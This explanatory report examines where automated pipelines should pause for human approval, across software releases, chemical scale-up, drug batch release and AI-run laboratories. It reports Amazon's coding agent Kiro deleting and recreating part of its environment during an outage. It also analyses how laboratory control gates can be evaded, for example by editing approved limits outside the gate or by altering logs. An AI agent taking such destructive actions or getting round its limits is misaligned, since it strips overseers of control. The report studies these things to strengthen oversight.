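CrowdStrike describes the rule files as configuration data, not code. Many companies check configuration less strictly, but a data file can crash a machine just as a program can. Whether a change has to pause at a gate should therefore depend on what it could break, regardless of file type.

### Approval boards

Many companies also require a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that wrote the change, to approve it before release. If the board meets every two weeks, a change that is ready on a random day waits a week on average.

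DORA, a research group at Google, has published the best-known evidence against such boards. For *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), it surveyed people who work in software about their approval process and four measures of performance: how often they release, how long a change takes to reach users, how often changes fail, and how quickly they restore service. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if an outside board or senior manager had to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

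*Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, drew on more than 23,000 responses to earlier surveys in the same series. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the book's conclusion that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

DORA's explanation is that approvals slow down releases, so teams put more changes into each one. Suppose 1 change in 50 is faulty. If a team releases changes one at a time, 2% of releases fail, and the engineers know which change caused the failure. If a board approves 50 changes at once, 64% of releases contain at least one fault, and the engineers have to search 50 changes to find it.

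The same arithmetic weakens the finding about failed changes. If the board caught half of the faulty changes, 39% of its releases would still contain a fault, compared with 2% for the team that releases changes singly. Comparing the share of releases that fail could therefore hide the benefit of a board that catches many faults. The 2019 survey also recorded failure rates in wide bands. The best band ran from 0% to 15%, so an improvement from 14% to 7% would not show up.

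The performance groups are also biased against approval steps, because any such step lengthens the time a change takes to reach users, which is one of the four measures. DORA itself observes that organisations often add approvals after problems with releases, so unreliable software may lead to approval boards as well as result from them.

All the answers are self-reported. DORA found respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so most of them probably already knew its methods. Martin Fowler, a software engineer, wrote a foreword to *Accelerate* and largely agrees with its advice, but he would have more confidence in the results if other teams confirmed them using different approaches.

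Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed about a million changes at financial firms, rather than relying on a survey of developers, and found that review boards had approved over 90% of the major changes they examined. Some boards had not rejected a single change in 2019, according to sysdesign-wiki, an online reference on software design. Most of the changes may have been sound, but a board that never rejects anything can prevent failures only indirectly, for example by making teams prepare more carefully because they expect questions.

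### Separation of duties

Approval from a second person is worth requiring even if it does little to catch ordinary mistakes. An employee who can write and release code alone can also steal money or install a hidden way into the system, and so can anyone who takes over that employee's account. Staged rollout is a weak defence against this, because malicious code can run without causing visible problems in the canary group.

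Rules for payment cards and US federal computer systems often require separation of duties, which means that someone other than the author must approve each change. DORA agrees with the aim but says a colleague on the same team can give this approval during code review, as long as the system records who wrote the change and who approved it. Software can also enforce limits that no colleague can waive, for example by blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount.

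A teammate is also more likely to understand the code. In its current guidance, DORA warns that board members who aren't closely involved in a change may not understand its implications. It recommends identifying high-risk changes early and giving them extra scrutiny. Boards would then focus on coordinating teams and making business decisions, such as whether an earlier launch is worth the added risk.

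*The New Change Management*, from the research firm Forrester, reports that effective change management had one of the strongest correlations with high availability, meaning that systems were running more of the time. Sending every change to a board, however, had no correlation with availability, business results or the rate of failed changes. The first finding is compatible with DORA's research, which, as Forrester points out, concerns who approves changes and does not show that companies should stop managing them.

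Forrester's result is also a correlation, and managers may call a process effective because their systems rarely fail. Still, both organisations measured the rate of failed changes, and neither found that central approval lowered it. It is probably best to use a colleague's review and a staged rollout for most changes, and a slower review for the few that could do great damage.

### AI-written code

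AI puts more pressure on this arrangement by helping developers produce more changes. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025, 90% of whom used AI at work. Those who relied on it more reported faster delivery but also more instability, meaning more releases that needed immediate repair and more unplanned releases to fix incidents.

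A year earlier, DORA had estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% rise in instability and a 1.5% fall in delivery speed. By 2025 the effect on speed had become positive, but instability was still higher.

DORA tested some developers' argument that instability matters less if AI also helps them repair faults quickly. It found no sign that AI use reduced the harm from instability, which was still associated with worse products and more burnout. The survey has the same weaknesses as DORA's earlier work, and 61% of respondents never used AI as an agent that works in the background, so it provides little evidence about today's coding agents, which make many more changes by themselves. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), a newer DORA report similarly found that AI increases disorder in organisations that lack clear workflows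 and strong reviews.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) describes a report in which four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI code. That share could be high even if each change is unlikely to cause an outage. A company that releases 1,600 AI-written changes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, has an 80% chance of at least one. Nobody can tell whether AI made outages more likely without knowing how many changes were released and how often human-written code causes outages.

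Companies seem to be growing more cautious. A global survey in Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) found that 74% of large enterprises had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deploying it. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) covers organisations that use autonomous agents. The share of respondents that allowed some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect different respondents.

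### Amazon and senior sign-off

The best-documented case of a company reportedly adding human approval is disputed. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused several outages at the company's cloud business, AWS. In a December 2025 outage that lasted 13 hours, the agent deleted and recreated part of its environment, according to Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026). Amazon blamed people instead of the AI. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that the company also called the two December outages "extremely limited", with one affecting a single service in parts of mainland China and the other apparently invisible to customers.

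In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week. One lasted six hours and stopped customers from checking out or opening their accounts, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. An internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon then told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times.

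Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it did not require senior approval, that only one of the incidents it had discussed involved AI, and that AI-written code had caused none of them. Wharton reports that, according to Amazon, an engineer had acted on inaccurate information.

If Amazon is right about the causes, a rule that covers only AI-written code would have missed all of these incidents. The rule as the newspaper describes it covers "AI-assisted" changes, which means almost every change when nearly every developer uses AI. Senior engineers would have to review minor and dangerous changes alike, and as their queue grew, they might start approving changes as automatically as many developers approve an agent's single actions. A rule based on what a change could damage would send them far fewer cases, and engineers couldn't avoid it by failing to mention that they used AI.

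Neither account includes measured results. Amazon has not published how many faulty changes senior engineers stop, or how long other changes wait for their review.

### When rollback fails

Staged rollout works best when restoring the old version ends the harm. CrowdStrike's failure shows that restoring it can be difficult even when the problem is a simple crash. The company withdrew the file after about an hour and a half, but many machines crashed before they could download the correction, and people had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online ten days after the release.

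Some actions have effects that no software update can reverse:

| What the faulty version does | What remains after a rollback | Protection needed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes data | The data is still missing | A recent backup, and a delay before deletion becomes permanent |
| Leaks a password or private record | Other people may have copies | Access only to the secrets it needs, and a way to replace passwords quickly |
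| Sends money | The recipient has the money | A limit on total payments, and a delay before large ones |
| Sends a command to equipment | The valve has opened or the oven has overheated | Limits built into the equipment that the new software cannot change |

The size of the first stage then has to depend on how much loss the company can accept. Suppose a new payment program might send each customer £500 too much. With 10,000 customers in the first stage, the company could lose £5 million before it noticed. If it can accept a loss of only £10,000, the first stage can include at most 20 customers. A stage that small has a 95% chance of revealing a fault only if the fault affects at least 14% of payments. Rarer faults will probably reach the next stage.

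A company can avoid this limit by running the new version without letting it act. The old program keeps sending the money, while the new one calculates the same payments and software compares the results. This shadow test can cover every customer, so it can reveal rare errors in the amounts without paying anyone the wrong sum. It can't reveal a fault in the step that sends the money, so the company still needs a small first stage and a cap on payments. The test is also less useful for equipment, because the effect of opening a valve depends on what happens afterwards.

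Deletion is easier to make reversible. The program can hide a record first and erase it a month later, which gives slow faults time to appear. Backups help too, but restoring a nightly backup can still lose a day's work, and a backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work. In DORA's 2019 survey, only 40% of respondents tested recovery on live systems at least once a year, for example by switching to a spare data centre. An operator that relies on rollback as its main protection should rehearse it before letting an agent release changes.

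## Pausing before physical production is scaled up

Making a physical product in larger quantities can create hazards that weren't present at small scale. A large batch of chemicals can overheat where a small one stayed cool, and one bad batch of medicine can reach thousands of patients. A pipeline can pause before the factory makes its first large batch if the harm would come from making the product, before each finished batch leaves if it would come from using the product, or at both points if it could come from either.

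### Why large vessels overheat

Many chemical reactions produce heat throughout the mixture, which loses it mainly through the walls of the vessel. If a vessel is made ten times as wide and keeps its shape, its surface grows 100-fold and its volume 1,000-fold, so each litre has only a tenth as much cooling surface. *Kinetic-free sizing criterion* (Maestri, Petrella and Rota, 2024) gives the same rule for industrial reactors.

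Suppose a one-litre flask can remove five times as much heat as its reaction produces:

| | One-litre flask | Vessel ten times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1 litre | 1,000 litres |
| Cooling surface | 1 | 100 |
| Heat produced | 1 | 1,000 |
| Most heat the cooling can remove | 5 | 500 |

The flask has plenty of cooling to spare, but the vessel can remove only half the heat produced in it, so the mixture gets hotter and the reaction speeds up. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives the rule of thumb that heat production doubles with every 10°C rise, while cooling increases only linearly. If the coolant starts 50°C colder than the mixture, a 10°C rise increases cooling from 500 to 600 and heat production from 1,000 to 2,000. The shortfall in cooling rises from 500 to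 1,400 and keeps growing, which chemists call a thermal runaway.

Chemists can miss this danger in a flask, which loses heat easily, but they can detect it in a small, well-insulated sample. If no heat escapes, the final temperature depends on the recipe, not the quantity, because ten times as much mixture gives off ten times as much heat but also needs ten times as much to warm up. The Health and Safety Executive recommends screening tests on a few milligrams to find the temperature at which materials decompose. Chemists then use an adiabatic calorimeter, an instrument that lets almost no heat escape, to measure how fast heat and gas build up in a runaway. A reviewer can have all these results before anyone fills the large vessel.

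### The T2 Laboratories explosion

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes how T2, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, took a petrol additive from laboratory tests to full production. One of the two owners, a chemist, ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor. The company then built a plant around a used 2,450-gallon (about 9,300-litre) reactor. If the two reactors had the same shape, each litre in the large one had about a twenty-first of the cooling surface that a litre had in the small one.

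The laboratory reactor had needed no cooling, and occasionally needed heating. The chemist's tests never went above 193°C, so they missed a reaction that the Board's tests later found. Above 199°C, the sodium in the recipe reacts with the solvent fast enough to raise the temperature by 1,300°C a minute.

One of T2's design consultants identified the need for a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a process and asks what would happen if, for example, the cooling failed. The Board found no evidence that T2 ever did one.

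Full-size production began in January 2004. The first batch gave off unexpected heat, the fifth ran out of control, and the tenth also got hotter than planned. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, so it could not isolate the cause. Robert Hall, a Board investigator quoted in ioMosaic's *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023), said the owners' reaction to the near misses was "just to make another batch." After the eleventh batch, T2 told investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005, it made its batches a third larger, and the Board found no record of any new analysis.

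On 19 December 2007, during Batch 175, the operator reported a cooling problem and had a colleague call the owners. Ten minutes after the call, the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, 28 of them members of the public at nearby businesses.

The best place for a pause to catch the hazard was before the first full-size batch. A reviewer who insisted on the hazard study and a calorimeter test would probably have learned about the second reaction. T2 could then have added a backup water supply and changed the reactor's pressure relief. The reactor's safety disk was set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch, and the Board thinks a setting of 75 would probably have released the pressure in time. The pause might have caused very little delay, because T2 had at least two years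 between its laboratory work and its first production batch in which to run the tests.

The increase in batch size was another opportunity to pause, but reviewers who considered only the effect of the extra third could have missed the problem, because the fifth batch had run out of control at the original size. The Board does not conclude that smaller batches would have been safe. T2's record was also misleading. The company made 133 of the larger batches without an explosion, but there would be a 5% chance of a run that long even if each batch had a 1 in 45 chance of exploding.

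### When a larger batch needs a review

T2's process fell outside the main US rules for hazardous chemical plants. Those rules cover listed chemicals and large quantities of flammable liquid, and T2's mixture fell into neither category. More than half of the 167 serious reactive accidents the Board documented between 1980 and 2001 also involved chemicals the rules did not cover. An automated pipeline therefore shouldn't rely on a list of chemicals to trigger a pause. Its software can also stop any batch larger than the ones people have tested.

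Limiting batch size alone is not enough, however. In 2006, Synthron, a company in North Carolina, received an order for slightly more of an additive than its normal recipe would produce. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Synthron Case Study* (2007), managers scaled up the recipe and put all the extra monomer, the ingredient that reacts, into the reactor at the start. This more than doubled the rate at which the reaction released energy. The cooling system could not keep up, and the reaction ran out of control. A gate that checked only batch size might have let this change through, so the approved limits also need to cover when and how fast each ingredient is added.

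A company can save time by calculating how hot a mixture would get with no cooling. Maestri and colleagues consider calorimeter tests mandatory if that temperature could cause dangerous pressure. If it couldn't, they would let the operator run a few batches in the full-size reactor and use the measurements to work out how much extra cooling the reactor needs. Those batches may be poor quality, but the operator can throw them away.

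### How drug companies validate a process

A medicine can be safe to make and still harm the people who take it. The US drug regulator therefore expects a company to show that its full-size process works before it sells anything. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) divides this work into three stages:

1. **Process design.** The company defines its commercial process, using what it learned during development and scale-up.
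2. **Process qualification.** It checks the building and equipment, then tests whether the process can reliably make the drug at commercial scale.
3. **Continued process verification.** It keeps collecting data during routine production to make sure the process stays under control.

The pause comes between qualification and the first sale. FDA normally expects the company to have finished its initial conformance batches, made at full scale under normal conditions, before that sale. The company itself judges whether the evidence is good enough, although FDA can inspect it.

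Companies used to treat three good batches in a row as proof that a process worked. Yang points out in *Process Validation* that this doesn't show how likely future batches are to pass. A process that spoils 1 batch in 5 still has a 51% chance of making three good ones in a row. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10 with 95% confidence, a company would need 29 good batches in a row, which could be very expensive to make before it had sold any.

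Measurements can provide more information than a count of passes. Suppose each tablet must contain between 95 and 105 milligrams of a drug. Three batches in which every tablet contains 99 to 101 milligrams are much more reassuring than three whose tablets span the whole permitted range, even though all six batches pass. FDA accordingly advises companies in its current guidance to find out what makes their product vary and to control that variation in proportion to the risk.

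Waiting for this evidence can harm patients who have no other treatment. For drugs that treat serious conditions, an internal FDA manual (2022) allows some flexibility in how much information on validation and scale-up a company must supply before approval.

### Releasing each batch

Because a good process can still produce a bad batch, the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) requires a Qualified Person, an expert named on the manufacturer's licence, to certify every batch of medicine in the EU before it goes on sale. According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*, this person must ensure that the company made and checked the batch in line with national law, the drug's marketing authorisation and the quality rules for making medicines, known as good manufacturing practice (GMP).

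This gate leaves little room for confusion because it applies to every batch, a specific person has to release the work, and a batch without a certificate stays in quarantine. But one person can't check everything. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* explains that the Qualified Person can delegate work on 21 of the listed responsibilities and rely on the company's quality systems, provided there is continuing assurance that this reliance is justified. If those systems provide bad information, the Qualified Person may certify a bad batch in good faith.

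Testing the finished product can't make up for a poorly understood process. Many tests destroy the sample, so the laboratory can examine only a small part of a batch. If 1 tablet in 1,000 is faulty and the laboratory tests 30, there is a 97% chance that it will find nothing wrong.

### Rejected batches and recalls

In early 2021, a factory in Baltimore contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's vaccine, which it made in the same building. The batch would have supplied about 15 million doses, but quality checks caught the mistake before release, and none reached patients.

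The checks on valsartan, a blood pressure drug, were less successful. In 2012, the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai changed how it made the active ingredient. The new process created traces of NDMA, a probable carcinogen, but routine tests did not cover it. Batches kept passing until 2018, when the discovery of NDMA led to recalls in many countries. A second Qualified Person would have seen the same clean test results. The better time to catch the problem was 2012, when a reviewer could have asked what by-products the new process might form.

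Neither case gives a detection rate. Drug companies don't routinely publish how many batches they reject, and recalls include only faults somebody eventually finds. A company with 30 justified rejections and two recalls would seem to catch 94% of its bad batches. If another eight bad batches had reached patients unnoticed, the true figure would be 75%.

Process validation failures, such as inadequate sampling and poor checks on equipment, are among the problems FDA inspectors cite most often, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Regulatory Expectations on Lifecyle Approach to Process Validation*. These citations suggest that many companies have weak gates, but they don't show how many bad batches get through.

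### Testing during production

A standard sterility test takes 14 days because microbes need time to grow. If a factory makes one batch a day, it will have made 14 more by the time it gets the first result, and any fault that spoiled the first batch may have spoiled the others too.

Testing during production can find some faults much sooner than testing the finished product. For example, a sensor can shine near-infrared light on tablets as they leave the press and estimate how much of the drug they contain. If the amount starts to drift, software can stop the press within minutes, before the whole batch is spoiled. US drug manufacturing rules require testing during production, even for well-designed processes. In real-time release testing, the manufacturer also uses measurements made during production in place of some tests on the finished product.

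The sensor can also check many more tablets than a laboratory. If 1 tablet in 1,000 is faulty, a sensor that measures 3,000 tablets has a 95% chance of measuring at least one faulty one, compared with 3% for a laboratory that tests 30. The Qualified Person still decides whether to release the batch, but can do so soon after production ends.

For some products, a manufacturer can avoid the 14-day wait too. If it sterilises sealed containers with heat, regulators may let it release them based on the recorded temperature and time. These methods work only for properties that the instruments can measure. A near-infrared sensor that checked the amount of valsartan in each tablet would not have detected traces of NDMA.

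### AI in release decisions

The European Commission opened a consultation in July 2025 on Annex 22, a new set of draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency drafted the rules with PIC/S, an international organisation of medicines inspectorates.

According to GMP-Verlag's *Annex 22*, the draft advised that critical manufacturing applications should not use generative AI, large language models, or other models that adapt during use or give probabilistic answers. Critical applications presumably include deciding whether a batch is fit for release.

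Many respondents opposed a complete ban on particular technologies. GMP-Verlag's *European GMP Regulations* reports that they wanted rules based on the intended use and how critical it is. The agency scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 and is reassessing the restriction. No final version had replaced the draft by August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software vendor.

Until the EU adopts a final version, companies have to follow the existing rules on computer systems, according to Scilife, another software vendor. The draft is more specific about AI. It includes guidance on independent test data, on detecting when a model's inputs have drifted from those it was tested on, and on confidence thresholds, which a company could use to send uncertain cases to a person.

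The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is already using its general rules to act against misuse of AI. In April 2026, it issued a warning letter that included a section on the inappropriate use of AI in manufacturing.

Annex 16 requires a Qualified Person to certify each EU batch, even if AI prepares the evidence. This may be weak protection if the person reads only an AI-written summary and nearly every summary recommends release. A company could measure the risk by planting errors in copies of old batch records and counting how many the Qualified Person catches.

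### Why medicines don't get a staged rollout

A software company can often roll back a faulty update. A drug company can keep a batch in a warehouse while it runs tests, but it can't remove a dose that a patient has already taken. If the company discovers a fault after patients have used 60,000 doses from a batch of 100,000, a recall can protect people from at most the other 40,000.

A staged rollout would also use patients to find manufacturing faults. As with machines in a software rollout, it would take about 3,000 patients to reveal a fault that harms 1 in 1,000, and three of them would be injured on average. Looking for the fault in a laboratory first is safer, so the gate belongs before release. Clinical trials also expose people in stages, but the participants have agreed to take part and researchers monitor them closely.

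Quarantine is practical for most medicines because they keep for months or years. But fluorine-18, a radioactive material used in medical scans, loses half its activity every 110 minutes, so manufacturers release it before the sterility test is finished and rely on faster checks and a validated process.

Quarantine also doesn't protect the people who make the product. T2's reactor exploded before the batch was finished, so a pipeline that scales up dangerous chemistry has to pause before anyone fills the larger vessel.

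## Pausing inside a loop that repeats

A loop repeats design, synthesis and testing, so its operator has to decide how often it should pause as well as where. A person can approve every round, or approve limits once for a whole campaign and leave software to enforce them. The loop can also run until something forces it to halt, such as a strange result or an exhausted budget. An operator can combine these schemes.

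### How often to stop

Suppose each round has a 1 in 200 chance of starting a fault, such as a partly blocked dispenser, that spoils every round until someone finds it. A spoiled round wastes $400. A review also costs $400, including the wait, and always finds the fault.

If people review the loop every k rounds, the reviews cost c/k per round, where c is the cost of one review. A fault lasts for about half an interval on average, so it costs about p × L × k/2 per round, where p is the chance of a new fault and L is the cost of a spoiled round. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal:

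k = √(2c / (p × L))

In this example, k is 20. An alarm can make it economical to pause less often. Suppose software detects 80% of faults after one spoiled round and raises a false alarm in 1 round in 100, and each alarm triggers a $400 review of its cause.

| When people review the loop | Average cost per round |
|---|---|
| Before every round | $402 |
| Every 20 rounds | $40 |
| Once per 100-round campaign | $90 |
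| Once per 100-round campaign, and after each alarm | $31 |
| Every 50 rounds, and after each alarm | $25 |

Scheduled reviews are still worth having because the alarm misses a fifth of the faults. Without an alarm, the best interval between reviews is 20 rounds. It falls to about 12 if reviewers find only half the faults, or to two if a spoiled round costs $40,000 instead of $400.

The formula covers damage that builds up over many rounds. If one round could injure someone, a review between rounds comes too late, so the loop needs a gate before the dangerous step in every round.

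Approving each round is practical when rounds are few and large, like the six in the GPT-5 loop, but much less so when each round is a single 15-minute measurement.

### One approval for 28 samples

Liu and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested campaign approval on a loop of single measurements. Their AI agent ran an LC-MS, an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components partly by mass. The agent was looking for the best oxidant for turning a simple chemical, p-toluidine, into an orange-dye compound. It proposed a 28-well plate with six oxidant systems at four doses each, plus four controls. Chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared the plate by hand. The agent then submitted the measurements and interpreted the results.

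The agent drafted its own limits, and the software displayed them on an approval card. The limits fixed the objective, method, permitted wells, injection volume and maximum number of injections (one injection is one measurement). The researcher clicked "Approve" once and could still switch off the agent's power to act at any time afterward.

Software checked each request in several places. The laboratory server compared it with the approved limits, and the record system confirmed that the sample existed. The computer beside the instrument then checked that the method was on an approved list, that nobody else was using the instrument, and that its queue had room. The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

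| Reason | Requests stopped |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched on the agent's power to act | 1 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

All 12 came in the first 52 minutes. Most prevented duplicates or clashes, and none involved an unapproved method or an overspent budget. The checks evidently catch ordinary mistakes, but the campaign provides little evidence of how well they would work against an agent that repeatedly tried to exceed its limits.

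The checks also don't cover chemical hazards. That mattered little here, because people had already made the samples and the agent only chose what to measure. A loop that mixed its own chemicals would need a hazard review before anyone approved its limits.

The agent analysed 16 results during the 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher. The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells. Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant, and a separate analysis with the instrument maker's software gave the same result.

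Because the researcher asked for every well, this campaign could not test the agent's ability to choose between them. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns on the saved data, with different injection limits. The agent typically needed about seven injections to reach the best condition, compared with 14.5 for a random order. It never found the best condition with a limit of one or two injections, found it in two of three campaigns with a limit of four, and always found it with a limit of eight or more.

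With a limit of 28 injections, enough for every well, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best condition only on the 21st. This was a single simulated campaign and may not be typical, but it suggests that a budget can change how an agent searches as well as when it stops. An operator who sets a generous limit to avoid interruptions may get a less selective search.

### The limit that changed outside the gate

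Liu and colleagues report one weakness in their approval process. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the team raised the injection limit from 20 to 30 by editing the campaign record. The change did no harm and proved unnecessary, since the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But the software checks requests against the approved limits, so anyone who can rewrite those limits can change what the checks allow.

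The limit also applied to only 20 of the 32 injections. The other 12 took place outside the campaign. Eleven were single injections that the agent submitted before the researcher approved the campaign, and one was a blank. A limit meant to protect a scarce sample or restrict a hazard has to count every run, however it is requested.

An amendment could have gone through the same approval card, with the old and new limits side by side. The agent could have kept working under the old limit while the amendment was pending, so the extra approval need not have delayed any measurements.

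### Reviewed commands and frozen files

Campaign approval works only if software can keep individual actions within the limits. PUDA, the system that Ren and colleagues built for laboratory hardware, does this with drivers, small programs that engineers write for each instrument. The agent can use only the reviewed commands that a driver provides, such as moving to a position or dispensing a volume.

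The agent cannot rewrite a driver during an experiment, so it cannot solve a problem mid-run by changing the code that controls the machine. It can help improve a driver between experiments, but people must review and validate the new version and restart the service before its commands are added to the list.

A sequence of reviewed commands can still be dangerous. "Add 10 millilitres" and "heat to 80°C" may both be reasonable for some mixtures but not others. Ren and colleagues leave chemical safety to range checks, physical interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval.

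*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent more freedom. The agent builds a digital copy of the laboratory, writes new robot skills and, with the user's approval, refines them by trial and error on the real robot. In one experiment, it made quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, in a 96-well plate. A person approved the plan, and the agent wrote a protocol of 236 commands and tested it in a simulator.

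The system then recorded the protocol's hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The gateway to the robot was set to reject any file with a different hash. This ensures that the robot runs the same protocol that passed the checks, but it cannot make up for a poor check, and in this case the system had verified a protocol it wrote itself.

### Operating limits and simulation

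*Safe-SDL* proposes limits on the state of the whole laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, stocks and robot positions. For example, if the maximum temperature is 80°C and T is the temperature, 80 − T must not fall below zero.

An action passes through six steps. The software records the request, then locks the equipment so no other program can use it. Next, it simulates the action and tests the result against the limits. The simulation has to cover the whole path, because a mixture can overheat on its way to a safe final temperature. If the action passes, the machine carries it out while sensors check for any difference from the prediction. Finally, the software confirms that the equipment reached the intended state.

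Another layer corrects commands while the machine is running. Suppose the temperature limit for a mixture is 80°C, and the controller lets it use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin per minute. At 60°C, the mixture may warm by 2°C a minute, but at 78°C by only 0.2°C. If the AI's command would heat it faster, the controller sends the closest command that meets the rule.

This can make a pause unnecessary if the controller can control the temperature, but turning down the heater will not stop a runaway reaction that produces its own heat.

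In *Safe-SDL*'s main example, an AI planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The software rejects the plan because a simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300°C, and the planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented case but reports no measured success rate, and its first version leaves deployment results to later versions.

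Google's VERID system provides better evidence about simulation, because its developers tested it on a real liquid-handling robot with water and food colouring. Every block of commands must pass a simulation before it reaches the robot. According to *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, the simulator caught an agent trying to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips needed at least 72.0 millimetres, but the trough was 71.2 millimetres long.

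The simulator missed other faults. In one experiment, each step should have halved the concentration of a dye, but for three of the four dyes it divided the concentration by only about 1.4 to 1.5. Dense dye had stayed at the bottom of the wells, and some tips had pressed against the floor. In another experiment, dye stuck to the inside of the tips and later washed into the wells, adding about 41% to the intended amount. The simulator tracked volumes and positions but did not model these effects, so only the measurements revealed them.

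A loop needs checks on its results even if every action has passed a simulation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that control physical equipment, reports that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot.

### Halting on a trigger

The most obvious reason to halt the loop is a result outside its expected range. In the dye experiment, a rule that stopped the loop whenever a dilution step fell outside 1.8 to 2.2 would have caught the fault after the first plate. The corrected protocol averaged between 1.92 and 1.99, so it would normally have passed.

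The loop should also halt when the budget runs out or when it calls for a material that the approved limits do not cover. A changed goal needs a new approval because the old limits may no longer make sense. The goal changed in Toronto when the researcher stopped looking only for the best condition and asked for every well.

Repeated refusals are another warning sign. The Toronto software blocked identical repeats but returned the errors to the agent, which then adjusted its approach. That is reasonable when the error is a full queue, but if the agent keeps requesting a forbidden reagent, a person should find out why.

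Missing information can matter as much as a bad result. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a later version of the *Safe-SDL* gate that blocks further actions if a safety reading is out of date, a device stops sending its regular "heartbeat" signal, the safety margin becomes too small, or the loop runs out of time or retries. Monitoring continues while the laboratory waits for a reaction to finish.

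Each trigger adds false alarms. If five triggers each go off by mistake in 1 round in 100, a 100-round campaign will have about five unnecessary halts. Operators can reduce these by having software repeat a doubtful measurement once before it calls a person, if that is safe.

The software should enforce the triggers itself, because a gateway can block an action even if the model does not follow its instructions. GEN reports that Le Cong, a Stanford scientist who develops AI for laboratories, recommends adding a sentence to an AI's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is a sensible default for anything the limits do not cover, but it works only if the model follows it.

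### What has run on real equipment

| Design | Used on equipment | Untested or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto system | One approval per campaign, and software checks on each request | Emergency stop, halt for human review on a preset condition, and approved amendments |
| PUDA | Reviewed commands, in several laboratories | Simulator |
| Self-building laboratory | Approved plan and frozen protocol, in one quantum-dot experiment | No reported test of whether the gateway refuses an altered file |
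| VERID | Simulation before every block of commands, with dyes and water | Automatic referral of DNA synthesis for biosecurity screening |
| *Safe-SDL* | Similar features in existing systems | Measured performance of the complete framework |
| Zhang and colleagues' system | Basic control software and logging | Safety gate and recovery, which still need systematic hardware tests |

PUDA's use in several laboratories shows that the design is practical, but its effect on safety is unknown because Ren and colleagues do not report how many dangerous requests it has stopped. The Toronto campaign provides counts, but only for one plate and one instrument. Halting for human review when a preset condition occurs has the least support, because Liu and colleagues have not tested it and Zhang and colleagues have not yet published safety results.

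### What makes a pause binding

A loop must not be able to edit its own limits. The Toronto agent could not approve a campaign, exceed the injection limit, delete records or alter the history of its tool calls. However, the server checked the campaign limits in the same process that ran the agent, while the instrument's computer checked other things, such as the method and the queue. For dangerous work, a separate computer should check the limits again using its own copy, which the agent's account should not have permission to change.

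The log needs protection too, because reviewers rely on it to find out what happened. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the software must save a record of the request and the decision before it sends an action to a machine. But they acknowledge that someone with high-level access could alter the current log. PUDA can hash a project's records, which reveals later changes if somebody has kept the original hash elsewhere.

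Changes to the limits have to go through the same approval gate as the original limits. Otherwise, a busy team can approve a cautious campaign and loosen it by hand later the same day. The rule should also cover changes to a driver, a safety threshold or the list of approved methods, since each can have the same effect as a new limit.

The operator must decide which missing signals stop the loop. Under campaign approval, the loop may continue while the researcher says nothing, as it did in Toronto for more than eight hours. If a sensor, a safety program or the log stops responding, the loop has to stop, because the software can no longer check whether it is within its limits. The approval should also expire after a set time or number of runs, so that a forgotten campaign cannot continue indefinitely.

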